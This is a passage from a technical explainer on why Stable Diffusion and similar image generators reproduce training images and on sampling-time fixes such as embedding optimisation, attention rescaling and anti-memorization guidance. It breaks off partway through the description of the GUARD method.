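# Stopping released image generators from copying their training images: fixes at sampling time and fixes in the weights

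## How an image generator comes to reproduce its training images

A text-to-image diffusion model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes predicted noise step by step until a picture remains. The model stores what it learned in training in its weights, a long list of numbers in a file. Some developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish it, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can download and run the model. Stable Diffusion is the best-studied of these released models. Its version 1.4 has 890 million weights, and its developers trained it on captioned images from LAION, a collection that automated programs gathered from the web.

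Most pictures from Stable Diffusion match no training image that researchers can find, but a few prompts make it reproduce one almost exactly. This capacity is called memorization. The user usually gets no warning that the result is somebody's existing photograph, which may be private or under copyright.

### Training and sampling

During training, the model learns only to predict the noise in noisy pictures. Stable Diffusion does this on compressed pictures. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the technical sheet by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser that accompanies the download, an encoder shrinks each image by a factor of eight in height and width. A 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point, and a decoder turns such grids back into pictures at the end.

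At each training step the procedure picks a compressed training image $x_0$ with its caption $p$, a random time step $t$ and a sample of random noise $\epsilon$. It then mixes image and noise. In the notation of Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, the mixture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$$

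Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 from a fixed schedule. It falls as $t$ grows, so $x_t$ is nearly clean at small $t$ and nearly pure noise at large $t$.

The network that predicts the noise is $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. It receives the noisy image, the time step and the text embedding $e_p$, a list of 77 vectors into which a text encoder turns the caption. Stable Diffusion v1 uses a ready-made encoder, CLIP, whose own weights stay fixed throughout. Training adjusts $\theta$ so as to lower the denoising loss:

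$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,p),\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\,\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, e_p)\,\big\|^2$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over training pairs, time steps and noise samples, and the double bars denote the size of the difference between the true and predicted noise. The formula has no term that favours new images over copies. A network that could recognise a noisy version of a particular photograph and subtract exactly the right noise would have a very low loss on that photograph, so copying an image is one way to do the task well.

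To make a new picture, the sampling procedure works in reverse. It starts with pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in the image, removes part of that noise, and repeats the last two steps about 50 times. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, and with an ordinary prompt, a different seed gives a different picture.

Left to itself, the network often follows the prompt only loosely. Stable Diffusion therefore uses classifier-free guidance, which replaces the plain prediction with

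$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, e_\emptyset) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, e_\emptyset)\big)$$

where $e_\emptyset$ is the embedding of an empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance strength. The bracket holds the difference that the prompt makes to the predicted noise. With $s = 1$ the formula gives back the ordinary prediction with the prompt; the sample code on the model card sets $s$ to 7.5, which amplifies the difference considerably. For the empty-prompt prediction to be any good, the network needs practice without text, so CompVis dropped the caption from 10% of the examples in the last stage of training v1.4.

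The text embedding reaches the picture through layers of a type called cross-attention. Let $z_t$ be the network's internal representation of the noisy image, with one row for each location. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, write the layer as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V, \qquad Q = z_t W_Q,\quad K = e_p W_K,\quad V = e_p W_V$$

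The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which are part of the model's weights, produce a query for each image location and a key and a value for each of the 77 text vectors. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each query fits each key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax function turns the scores at each location into positive shares that add up to one, and the location receives a blend of the values in those proportions. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that in most text-to-image models, the noise predictor receives the prompt only through these layers. In those models, any words that trigger a copy must therefore act through these layers.

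### How researchers found the copies

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) conducted an early search for copied training images in Stable Diffusion's output. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, they used version 1.4 to generate an image for each of 9,000 random LAION captions, then looked for the nearest match among 12 million training images.

Comparing pictures on that scale requires an automatic measure, and the standard one in this field is the SSCD score. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* for content moderation, to recognise a banned picture when someone uploads it again with a crop, a blur or a line of text across it. They trained a network at Meta to turn each image into a short vector, so that altered versions of one image land close together and different images land far apart. The score for two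 pictures is the cosine similarity of their vectors. A value near 1 means that both almost certainly come from the same source image, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

About 170 of the 9,000 pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5. At that level the shared material was sometimes only an object or a background, for example the same sofa with a different painting above it. The true share is probably higher, because the 12 million images make up less than 0.6% of the model's training data. Every copy was of a training image other than the one whose caption had served as the prompt.

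A month later, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from Google and DeepMind, applied a much narrower test. It counted a training image as recovered only if the output matched it almost pixel for pixel, so a recognisable picture of Barack Obama that resembled no single training photograph did not count. The paper left open whether a network that can reproduce a picture "contains" it, a question courts have since had to consider. The team used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images as prompts. Measuring the distance between outputs and training images identified 94 recovered images. The paper reports a total of 109 after inspection by eye, although the "further 13" it mentions would make 107. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the recovered images, and 35% of the images carried an explicit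 notice restricting their use.

The Google figure, 94 out of 350,000, is about three in ten thousand, far below the Maryland figure of 1.88%, but the two measure different things. The Google figure is a share of training images and counts only near-perfect copies, while the Maryland figure is a share of generated pictures and includes partial copies. Neither gives the rate in everyday use. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues came closest to measuring that in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), where they ran 100,000 prompts from real users through the later version 2.1. Around 1,200 of the pictures, or 1.2%, scored above 0.5 when compared with some 400 million training images. The search may have missed copies because it covered only about 40% of the dataset, but it also counted some false matches, such as plain textures.

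Imagen, which is larger than Stable Diffusion and which Google had not released, also reproduced some of its training images. Nasr and colleagues recovered from it 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images and three images that occurred only once in its training data. The same attempt on 10,000 unusual images from Stable Diffusion's training data recovered none.

The copies described so far are examples of verbatim memorization, in which the model reproduces a complete training image. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, also describes template memorization, which is easier to miss. For example, online shops often publish the same photograph of a furnished room many times, changing only the colour of the carpet. Stable Diffusion reproduces the room exactly but varies the carpet's colour, so the output as a whole is not identical to any training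 image. Webster further divides verbatim copies into "matching" copies, where the model reproduces the image that belongs to the caption it was given, and "retrieval" copies, where it reproduces an image that belongs to a different caption.

In all these cases, the starting noise has little effect on the image. Wen and colleagues observed that a memorized prompt produces the same image from almost any seed, as if the text alone determined it.

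### Why some images and not others

Duplicates are an obvious likely cause because the training loss is an average over the training set. An image that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as an image that occurs once, so fitting it exactly reduces the loss by that much more. This effect depends on some images being repeated more than others. Somepalli and colleagues noted in their 2022 paper that if every image occurred a thousand times, the same amount of training would produce the same model as a dataset without repeats.

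Webster reports that almost a third of the two billion LAION images used to train Stable Diffusion v1 are near-duplicates. CompVis, the developers, state on the model card that "no additional measures were used to deduplicate the dataset" and that they observed "some degree of memorization" for duplicated images as a result.

The copies fit this account fairly well. In the 2022 search, training images that closely matched an output occurred 34.1 times on average in the searched data, compared with 11.6 times for a randomly chosen image. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates, though 100 is still only about one in a million training examples. This second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team looked for copies mainly among heavily duplicated images.

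But many images with hundreds of duplicates are never reproduced. In their 2023 paper, Somepalli and colleagues selected about 50 groups of near-identical images in LAION, each with at least 250 members, and prompted version 1.4 with captions from each group. Strong copying appeared only in groups whose captions were also alike. Webster likewise found that images the model copied exactly had repeated captions far more often than other heavily duplicated images did.

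A controlled experiment in the 2023 paper separates the two factors. The researchers trained version 2.1 further on 10,000 LAION images, making some five times as likely to be sampled as the rest. They measured copying by the 95th percentile of the outputs' SSCD scores, reasoning that an average over all outputs would obscure the copies.

| Training data | SSCD score at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|
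| No duplicates | 0.638 |
| Duplicated images, each time with the same caption | 0.663 |
| Duplicated images, with varied captions | 0.576 |

The differences are modest, and further training on 10,000 images only roughly approximates training on two billion. Still, repeating the images with varied captions led to less copying than not repeating them at all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that duplication alone causes copying.

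Somepalli and colleagues explain this by comparing a caption to a key. If one specific caption always accompanies one specific image, the network can learn to associate the two, and the caption can later retrieve the image. If the same image appears under twenty different captions, its association with any one of them is weaker. In a further test that supports this explanation, the team trained models on one set of pictures under different captioning schemes. Copying was lowest when every picture had the caption "An image" and highest when each had its own machine-written description. Captions of six random words gave an intermediate result, so captions seem to encourage copying most when they are both distinctive and related to what the picture shows.

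This also helps explain why short phrases can trigger a copy. In the 2022 search, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a description produced a particular sofa from the training data about 20% of the time. Sellers of wall art had presumably used that phrase repeatedly with pictures of that sofa.

Template memorization has the same cause but is harder to see. The usual tests do not flag the shop photographs as duplicates, because every carpet differs, so the photographs tend to remain after a developer removes duplicates from the data. The room around the carpet still enters the loss once for each colour on sale.

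Other influences are weaker or less certain. Longer training and a small training set both increase copying. Visually simple images are copied more often than complex ones, although the correlation in the 2023 experiments was only around −0.3.

In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) propose that the cause lies in the text embedding. CLIP's embedding always has 77 vectors, and Stable Diffusion v1 pads short prompts by repeating the end-of-text marker. Kim and No observe that CLIP's training directly optimises only the vector at that marker, which summarises the whole sentence. With a short prompt, the image model therefore receives dozens of near-copies of this summary. All the known memorized prompts have fewer than 40 word pieces. When Kim and No blanked out the vectors for the words themselves, the output stayed fairly close to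 the original copy (an SSCD score of 0.42 between the two pictures), but the resemblance vanished when they blanked out the padding (0.07).

These tests are good evidence that the padding carries the signal when the finished model makes a copy. They are weaker evidence about how the copy got into the weights, since every short prompt has padding and very few short prompts are memorized. Kim and No also attribute the near-disappearance of exact copies in version 2.1 to a change of padding, whereas most earlier work attributed it to the removal of duplicates. Version 2.1 differed from 1.4 in both respects, so comparing the two versions cannot show which change was responsible.

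### The standard test bed

Nearly all research on preventing copies uses Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the same 500 prompts, which are captions that Webster identified as likely to produce copies and published along with the code. Researchers run these prompts with and without a proposed fix and compare the results by SSCD score. An image that scores above 0.7 usually counts as a copy, though researchers often use a threshold of 0.5 when partial copies matter too. The lower threshold is harder to meet because a fix has to reduce the score further.

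Some prompts in this widely used set don't reliably produce copies. Wen and colleagues describe it as 500 memorized prompts whose outputs all score above 0.7. Kim and No rechecked the set and found that Webster had assigned a type of copy to only 345 of the prompts, of which 86 were matching verbatim copies. Some of the 500 produce a copy only from certain seeds, and others produce badly degraded pictures. Including these prompts lowers the average score before any fix is applied. For their experiments, Kim and No kept the 86 and added 372 stricter cases from a later collection.

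The score also gives false alarms on simple textures, pictures in a similar style and cartoons, which Somepalli and colleagues attribute to SSCD having been trained mostly on photographs.

Webster's prompts also draw copies from models that other people built by further training Stable Diffusion v1. Webster counted 71 exact copies from the original, 73 from a derived model called Openjourney and 90 from another called Realistic Vision. When Kim and No wrote, no one had systematically examined newer designs such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorization, so what researchers know about fixes comes mainly from a 2022 model.

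### Three places to intervene

A developer who wants to stop the copying can change the training run, the finished weights or the sampling procedure. In the training run, the developer can change the pairs $(x_0, p)$ that enter the loss, for instance by removing duplicates or varying the captions. Hintersdorf and colleagues object that this means retraining a model like Stable Diffusion from scratch, which takes a great deal of time and computing. The developer can avoid this by editing the finished weights, either setting some of the numbers in $\theta$ to zero or changing them with a short round of further training. Sampling-time fixes leave $\theta$ untouched and change the text embedding $e_p$, the attention shares or the guidance while each image is generated. They take the least time and computing, but they are part of the software that runs the model, so anyone who has downloaded the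 weights can avoid them by using other software.

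## Adjusting the text embedding before each image is made

The noise predictor receives the prompt only as the text embedding $e_p$. A fix can therefore break the link between a caption and a copied image before the first denoising step, by changing either the prompt's words or the vectors the encoder makes from them.

The crudest fix is to ban certain words from prompts. Wen and colleagues report that the image service Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid pictures resembling a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl. The model could still recreate the photograph from prompts that used other words.

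Somepalli and colleagues proposed changing the prompt at random instead. If a training image's exact caption prompts the model to copy it, a slightly altered caption should do so less often. They tried four versions on their model fine-tuned on duplicated images with repeated captions. Without a fix, its 95th-percentile SSCD score was 0.663. Inserting or substituting random words lowered the score to 0.555, and inserting random numbers, which are less likely to change the meaning, lowered it to 0.568. Repeating words from the prompt lowered it to 0.602, and adding a little random noise to the text embedding lowered it only to 0.639.

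Random words are easy to add to a prompt, but their meanings can show up in the picture, and the user can't tell how many are enough. Wen and colleagues wanted to calculate the change instead, so they needed a measurable sign that the model was about to copy a training image.

### The signal

With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise leaves its mark on the result. Different prompts run from the same seed often give pictures with similar layouts and colours. A memorized prompt overrides the starting noise, so the text must be pushing unusually hard. The size of the push is easy to measure, because classifier-free guidance already computes the noise prediction with and without the prompt. Wen and colleagues take the length of the difference and average it over the sampling steps:

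$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e_\emptyset)\big\|_2$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps included, which can be as few as one. A high $d$ suggests a memorized prompt. (One sentence in the paper has the threshold the wrong way round, but its plots leave no doubt.)

Wen and colleagues found this pattern by observation. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, later gave a mathematical reason for it. Any noise prediction $\epsilon$ implies an estimate of the finished picture, which one gets by solving the mixing formula for the clean image:

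$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

At the first step $x_t$ is pure noise, so without a prompt the network's best estimate of the final image is close to $\mu$, the average of all the training images. With a memorized prompt, its best estimate is already the training image $x^*$. The two estimates then differ by roughly $x^*-\mu$, and guidance of strength $s$ moves the combined estimate to about $\mu+s(x^*-\mu)$. An ordinary prompt fits many pictures, so the estimate is a blend of them and usually lies nearer to $\mu$.

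The proof assumes an ideal noise predictor, which Stable Diffusion does not have. But Kim and colleagues measured the estimates in version 1.4 and found that those for memorized prompts were closer to the training image from the first step onwards. The gap between the two predictions also stayed larger for most of the process.

The signal is less useful late in sampling. Each step's output goes into both predictions at the next step, so the prompt gradually influences even the prediction made without it. Near the end, both may point to the same training image, and the difference shrinks although a copy is forming. Kim and colleagues show that the difference can be small either because both predictions point to the training image or because neither does. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*,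 found a related weakness. When they set the network's time step to the low-noise end, the values of $d$ for memorized and ordinary prompts overlapped much more than at the high-noise end. The informative steps come first, so a developer can check a prompt before generating the picture.

### How well it detects memorized prompts

Wen and colleagues tested the signal on Webster's 500 prompts and 2,000 others from LAION, two further prompt collections and randomly generated strings. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen memorized prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. Using one image and only the first step, the check had an AUC of 0.960 and took 0.2 seconds. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary prompts were wrongly flagged, it caught 76% of the memorized ones. Averaging over the first ten steps raised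 this to 94% but took 1.9 seconds. Prompts that trigger only template copies tend to score somewhat lower than prompts that trigger exact copies.

The main alternative at the time, based on a method from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, generated many pictures from one prompt and checked whether they were alike. With 16 complete pictures, it reached an AUC of 0.934 and caught 52% at the same false-alarm rate, in about 40 seconds.

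Later measurements give similar AUCs but very different catch rates. For version 1.4, Asthana and Belagiannis list an AUC of 0.976 and a catch rate of 90% at 1% false alarms. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, report 0.943 and 34%. Both comparisons used 500 ordinary prompts, so the threshold for 1% false alarms depends on the five highest-scoring prompts, and a slightly different selection could change it a lot. The higher catch rate is therefore not a reliable guide for a developer who wants very few false alarms.

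Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, show that missed prompts make a fix less effective. Their fix alters the attention layers. When they applied it only to prompts flagged by the first-step signal, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the average SSCD score on the memorized prompts fell from 0.549 to 0.348. When they applied it to every prompt, the score fell to 0.208.

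### Lowering the signal

Once a prompt has a high score, the software can search for a nearby embedding with a lower one. Wen and colleagues define the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}(x_t,e)=\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e_\emptyset)\big\|_2$$

where $e$ starts out equal to $e_p$ and is the only thing that changes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Encode the prompt as $e_p$ and draw the starting noise.
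2. Run the network on that noise with $e$ and with the empty prompt, and compute $\mathcal{L}$.
3. If $\mathcal{L}$ has reached the target value, stop. Otherwise calculate how $\mathcal{L}$ depends on each number in $e$ and shift those numbers a little in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at most ten times. The result is an altered embedding, $e^*$.
5. Generate the picture in the usual way, with $e^*$ in place of $e_p$.

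Adam, a standard optimisation routine, computes the shifts in step 3 with a learning rate of 0.05. Wen and colleagues tried target values from 1 to 5.

The search must stop early because the embedding of the empty prompt gives $\mathcal{L}$ its minimum value, zero. That embedding would prevent the copy, but the image would have nothing to do with the user's prompt. A lower target for $\mathcal{L}$ therefore reduces copying but loosens the match with the prompt.

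Optimising over all the sampling steps would take far more computing. Wen and colleagues found that lowering the difference at the first step also lowers it at later ones. *Broken Memories* (2026) argues that a single adjustment at the start cannot respond to what happens at later steps, so it may correct too little or too much.

The same calculation also identifies the words that trigger copying. Wen and colleagues score each token (a word or piece of a word) by how much $\mathcal{L}$ changes when the token's vector changes. In their examples, replacing the two highest-scoring tokens prevented the copying, while extensive changes to the rest of the prompt did not. Some of these triggers were punctuation marks or words that seemed unimportant. A service could show the triggers to the user and suggest rephrasing.

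### How much copying it prevents

For their main test, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to memorize a known set of images. They trained it on 200 LAION images, each duplicated 200 times, and 120,000 different images meant to preserve its general ability, so the duplicates made up a quarter of the training examples. They repeated this with five different sets of 200 and compared their method with inserting one to eight random tokens. Besides the SSCD score, they measured the CLIP score, which is higher when CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt match more closely. For a given amount of copying, the optimised embedding kept the pictures closer to the prompt than the random tokens did. The random tokens often failed to prevent the copy and sometimes added unwanted objects.

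Repeating images 200 times in a short fine-tuning run is an artificial case. Lian and colleagues ran both methods on the released models, using the 500 prompts for version 1.4 and 219 for version 2.0, with eight pictures per prompt. The table gives the averages at four strengths, with SSCD measured against the training image.

| Method and strength | v1.4: SSCD | v1.4: CLIP | v2.0: SSCD | v2.0: CLIP |
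|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.512 | 0.301 | 0.631 | 0.295 |
| Random tokens, strongest | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.158 | 0.209 |
| Random tokens, strong | 0.191 | 0.239 | 0.215 | 0.246 |
| Random tokens, medium | 0.241 | 0.249 | 0.287 | 0.263 |
| Random tokens, weakest | 0.287 | 0.255 | 0.455 | 0.282 |
| Optimised embedding, strongest | 0.100 | 0.214 | 0.162 | 0.205 |
| Optimised embedding, strong | 0.187 | 0.253 | 0.242 | 0.243 |
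| Optimised embedding, medium | 0.286 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.251 |
| Optimised embedding, weakest | 0.344 | 0.277 | 0.372 | 0.273 |

Both methods reduce copying but make images match the prompt less closely. On version 1.4, the optimised embedding clearly gives the better tradeoff. At an SSCD score of about 0.29, its CLIP score is 0.270, against 0.255 for random tokens. It loses this advantage on version 2.0, where it scores 0.251 at the same level of copying, against 0.263 for random tokens. The 219 prompts for version 2.0 trigger almost only template copies, but that probably doesn't fully explain the change, because the optimised embedding also did better on template copies on version 1.4.

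Kim and No obtained much worse results. They ran the method with a target of 3 on their 458 strictly chosen prompts and compared each picture with the one from the unaltered prompt. The average SSCD score was 0.51, and with random tokens it was 0.58, so in many cases the fix hardly changed the picture. On all of Webster's 500 prompts, the averages were 0.65 and 0.70. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, partly because a picture can resemble the unaltered output without resembling any training image. The single fixed target may also explain part of the gap, because if a prompt's difference starts out below 3, the search stops immediately and leaves the embedding unchanged.

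Results for individual seeds also varied widely around the average. For the optimised embedding, the standard deviation across ten seeds was 0.35, so the same prompt could produce a copy from one starting noise but not from another. *MemBench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of memorized prompts for comparing such fixes, also judged the existing methods insufficient for practical use.

Part of the difficulty may be that the length of the difference is only a symptom of copying. Joo and colleagues tested this by separating the effects of their own attention-based fix on the direction and length of the guidance. Changing only the length lowered the average SSCD score from 0.547 to 0.499, while changing only the direction lowered it to 0.343. Altering the embedding changes both at once, so the method's success on some prompts does not show that the change in length was responsible. Asthana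 and Belagiannis kept the optimisation procedure but replaced the quantity it minimises, adding a term for the angle between the guidance and the prediction without the prompt. They report less copying than Wen and colleagues achieved, at the same CLIP score.

There is little evidence yet on newer models. When Lian and colleagues tried the 500 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, only 32 gave an SSCD score above 0.30. Those 32 averaged 0.337, well below the usual threshold for a copy. Random tokens and the optimised embedding both lowered that average to about 0.23.

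### What it costs, and what remains afterwards

Ordinary sampling only runs the network forwards. To work out how $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the embedding, the software must also work backwards through the calculation, which requires keeping the intermediate results in memory. Wen and colleagues therefore needed extra GPU memory, and the optimisation took up to 6 seconds per prompt. On newer hardware, Kim and No measured 3.55 seconds per image in total, compared with 3.31 for random tokens. A service can reduce the extra computation by running the detector first and optimising only the prompts it flags, but the cases the detector misses, described above, then go uncorrected.

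The search produces an altered embedding for one prompt and one starting noise. If the user changes the seed, $\mathcal{L}$ takes different values and the search has to start again from $e_p$. The calculation uses the released weights $\theta$ but never changes them. Wen and colleagues also used their signal to filter examples during training, which does affect the weights. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), which proposes another sampling-time fix, acknowledges that any method of this kind "does not (even attempt to) erase memorized information" from the weights.

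A company that runs the model on its own servers can run the optimisation on every request. A user who has downloaded the weights can skip it, and a memorized prompt will then copy its training image as before.

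## Changing attention and guidance while the image is made

Optimising the text embedding changes the prompt once, before the first denoising step. Other sampling-time fixes act during denoising. Some change how the cross-attention layers distribute attention among the text vectors, and others change how the sampler combines its noise predictions.

### Where the attention goes

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, compared how Stable Diffusion v1.4 distributes attention for memorized and ordinary prompts. Every prompt starts with the same beginning token, followed by the tokens for the words, an end marker and padding. Ren and colleagues call the end marker and padding summary tokens. The text encoder turns each token into a vector, working from left to right, so each vector reflects only its own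 token and the ones before it. The beginning token's vector thus carries no information about the prompt, while the summary tokens' vectors reflect all of it.

With ordinary prompts, the beginning token receives over 80% of the attention on average, and its share grows towards the end of sampling. Ren and colleagues conclude that the small remainder is enough to convey the prompt's meaning. With memorized prompts, the beginning token receives much less, and a few "trigger tokens" receive large shares throughout sampling.

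To measure how widely the attention spreads, they use its entropy:

$$E_t=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar a_i\log \bar a_i$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is token $i$'s share of the attention at step $t$, averaged over the network's layers and all image locations, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The entropy is zero if one token receives all the attention and about 4.3 if 77 tokens receive equal shares. Late in sampling, an ordinary prompt has low entropy because nearly all the attention goes to the beginning token, while a memorized prompt has higher entropy because its trigger tokens still receive a large share. At the very first steps, the memorized prompt has the lower entropy because the model uses only its trigger tokens, whereas it uses many different words of an ordinary prompt to lay out the picture.

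The triggers differ with the type of copy. When a caption belongs to a single image, most of the attention goes to the summary tokens, which identify the sentence as a whole. This fits Kim and No's finding that the padding carries the signal for a copy. For template copies, and for copies of an image with a different caption, more of the attention goes to words that many captions share.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the copy depends on these tokens. They removed tokens from the attention calculation one at a time, starting with those that received the least attention. Pictures from ordinary prompts changed early, while those from memorized prompts hardly changed even after 60% of the tokens were removed. Once more than 90% were gone, the memorized pictures changed quickly too.

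Entropy is less dependable as a detector. In Ren and colleagues' test, the entropy in one layer at the first step had an AUC of 0.993. Asthana and Belagiannis list an AUC of only 0.846 for attention entropy, which caught 12% of memorized prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Part of the gap may come from the choice of ordinary prompts, since GPT-4 wrote all of those in Ren and colleagues' test, while the later comparison mixed several sources.

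### Shifting attention back to the beginning token

The fix proposed by Ren and colleagues does not need a detector, because the software applies it to every prompt. It alters the logits, which are the scores $QK^T/\sqrt d$ before the softmax turns them into shares. If $\ell_1$ is the logit of the beginning token and the last $S$ tokens are summary tokens, the new logits are

$$\ell'=(C\ell_1,\ \ell_2,\ \ldots,\ \ell_{N-S},\ -\infty,\ \ldots,\ -\infty)$$

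Setting the summary tokens' logits to $-\infty$ gives them no share of the attention. Multiplying the beginning token's logit by a factor $C$ above 1 increases its share if that logit is positive.

As an invented example, suppose there are only four tokens, with logits of 4 for the beginning token, 2 for an ordinary word, 4 for a trigger word and 5 for a summary token. The softmax raises $e$ to each logit, which gives 54.6, 7.4, 54.6 and 148.4, and divides each result by their sum, 265.0. The beginning token's share is 54.6/265.0, or 20.6%. With $C=1.25$, the beginning token's logit becomes 5.

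| Invented example | Beginning token | Ordinary word | Trigger word | Summary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 20.6% | 2.8% | 20.6% | 56.0% |
| $C=1.25$ only | 41.4% | 2.1% | 15.2% | 41.4% |
| Mask only | 46.8% | 6.3% | 46.8% | 0% |
| Mask and $C=1.25$ | 70.5% | 3.5% | 25.9% | 0% |
| Mask and $C=2$ | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0% |

The mask alone more than doubles the trigger word's share, because the attention taken from the summary token is redistributed among the remaining tokens. Rescaling alone leaves the summary token with 41% of the attention, and it cannot single out the trigger word because it shrinks every other token's share by the same proportion. With $C=2$, the prompt has almost no influence.

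In the experiments, the average similarity between the outputs and the training images was 0.7 without a fix and fell to between 0.25 and 0.3 with the mask and $C$ between 1.1 and 1.25. Either change alone left some copies. Raising $C$ to 2 prevented copying but could lose part of the prompt's meaning, such as the identity and appearance of a named celebrity.

Ren and colleagues measured no added time from the fix, whereas embedding optimisation reduced copying by a similar amount but was about 20% slower. They judged image quality by FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones and is lower when the two are statistically closer. FID improved with the fix, probably because the copies had been so alike. FID does not measure whether each picture matches its prompt.

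### Steering away from a copy

A second group of methods leaves the attention unchanged and corrects the noise prediction at each step. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2024) introduced an early example, Anti-Memorization Guidance. At each step, the software estimates the finished picture $\hat x_0$ and looks for the most similar training image. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it corrects the noise prediction by weakening the guidance from the user's prompt, steering away from the caption of the matching training image, and pushing the picture directly towards a lower similarity score. The threshold starts low because early estimates are vague and don't closely resemble any training image.

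On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the method reduced the share of pictures with an SSCD score above 0.5 from 44.85% to zero. The CLIP score, on a scale of 100, fell only from 28.04 to 26.98. Random tokens lowered it to 22.63 and still left 15% of the pictures above the threshold. The zero is less surprising because the method directly pushes down the same score that the test measures. Without that direct push, 31.62% of the pictures remained above 0.5. A greater obstacle to using the method is that the software has to search the training data while it makes the picture. The tests relied on a ready-made search index for LAION's five billion images, which few people who run the model at home would have.

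The same three researchers and a co-author later dropped the search. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use the memorized prompt itself to find the direction to avoid. If the first-step signal described in the previous section flags a prompt, the sampler replaces the usual guidance with

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e_p)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e')-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e_p)\big)$$

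where $e'$ is the embedding of a reworded prompt. Ordinary guidance moves away from the prediction for an empty prompt. This version moves away from the prediction for the user's original prompt, which leads to the copy. It does so at every step, and this matters because the signal can rise again later even when an altered prompt has a low value at the first step.

GPT-4 supplies up to 25 rewordings, and the search stops at the first one whose signal is below the threshold. For "The No Limits Business Woman Podcast", it stopped at "The Empowered Business Woman's Podcast". Both parts are necessary, because steering away without a reworded prompt weakened the match with the user's text, and rewording alone did not reliably stop copies. Together they gave a better tradeoff than embedding optimisation, especially for copies of whole images. But each rewording takes about 0.9 seconds, so a prompt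 that needs all 25 would add over 20 seconds.

Another approach is to change the starting noise. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting Initial Noise to Mitigate Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, build on the idea of an "attraction basin", a region of the denoising path in which guidance pulls the picture towards a copy. Earlier work had proposed switching guidance on only after the path leaves this region, but a long wait produces pictures that match the prompt poorly. Han and colleagues found that the path leaves the region sooner from some starting noises than from others. One version of their method changes the noise slightly and still delays guidance. The other keeps changing the noise until the first-step signal is low enough for guidance to start immediately. This second version minimises the same quantity as embedding optimisation, but adjusts the starting noise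 $x_T$ instead of the embedding $e$.

### GUARD

GUARD (Guidance Using Attractive-Repulsive Dynamics), which *You Don't Need All That Attention* introduced in 2026, combines a change in attention with a change in guidance. It makes three noise predictions at each step: $\epsilon_\emptyset$ with an empty prompt, $\epsilon^-$ with the user's prompt as it stands, and $\epsilon^+$ with the user's prompt but reduced attention to the suspected triggers. It combines them as

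$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\emptyset+s\,(\epsilon^+-\epsilon_\emptyset)-r\,(\epsilon^--\epsilon_\emptyset)$$

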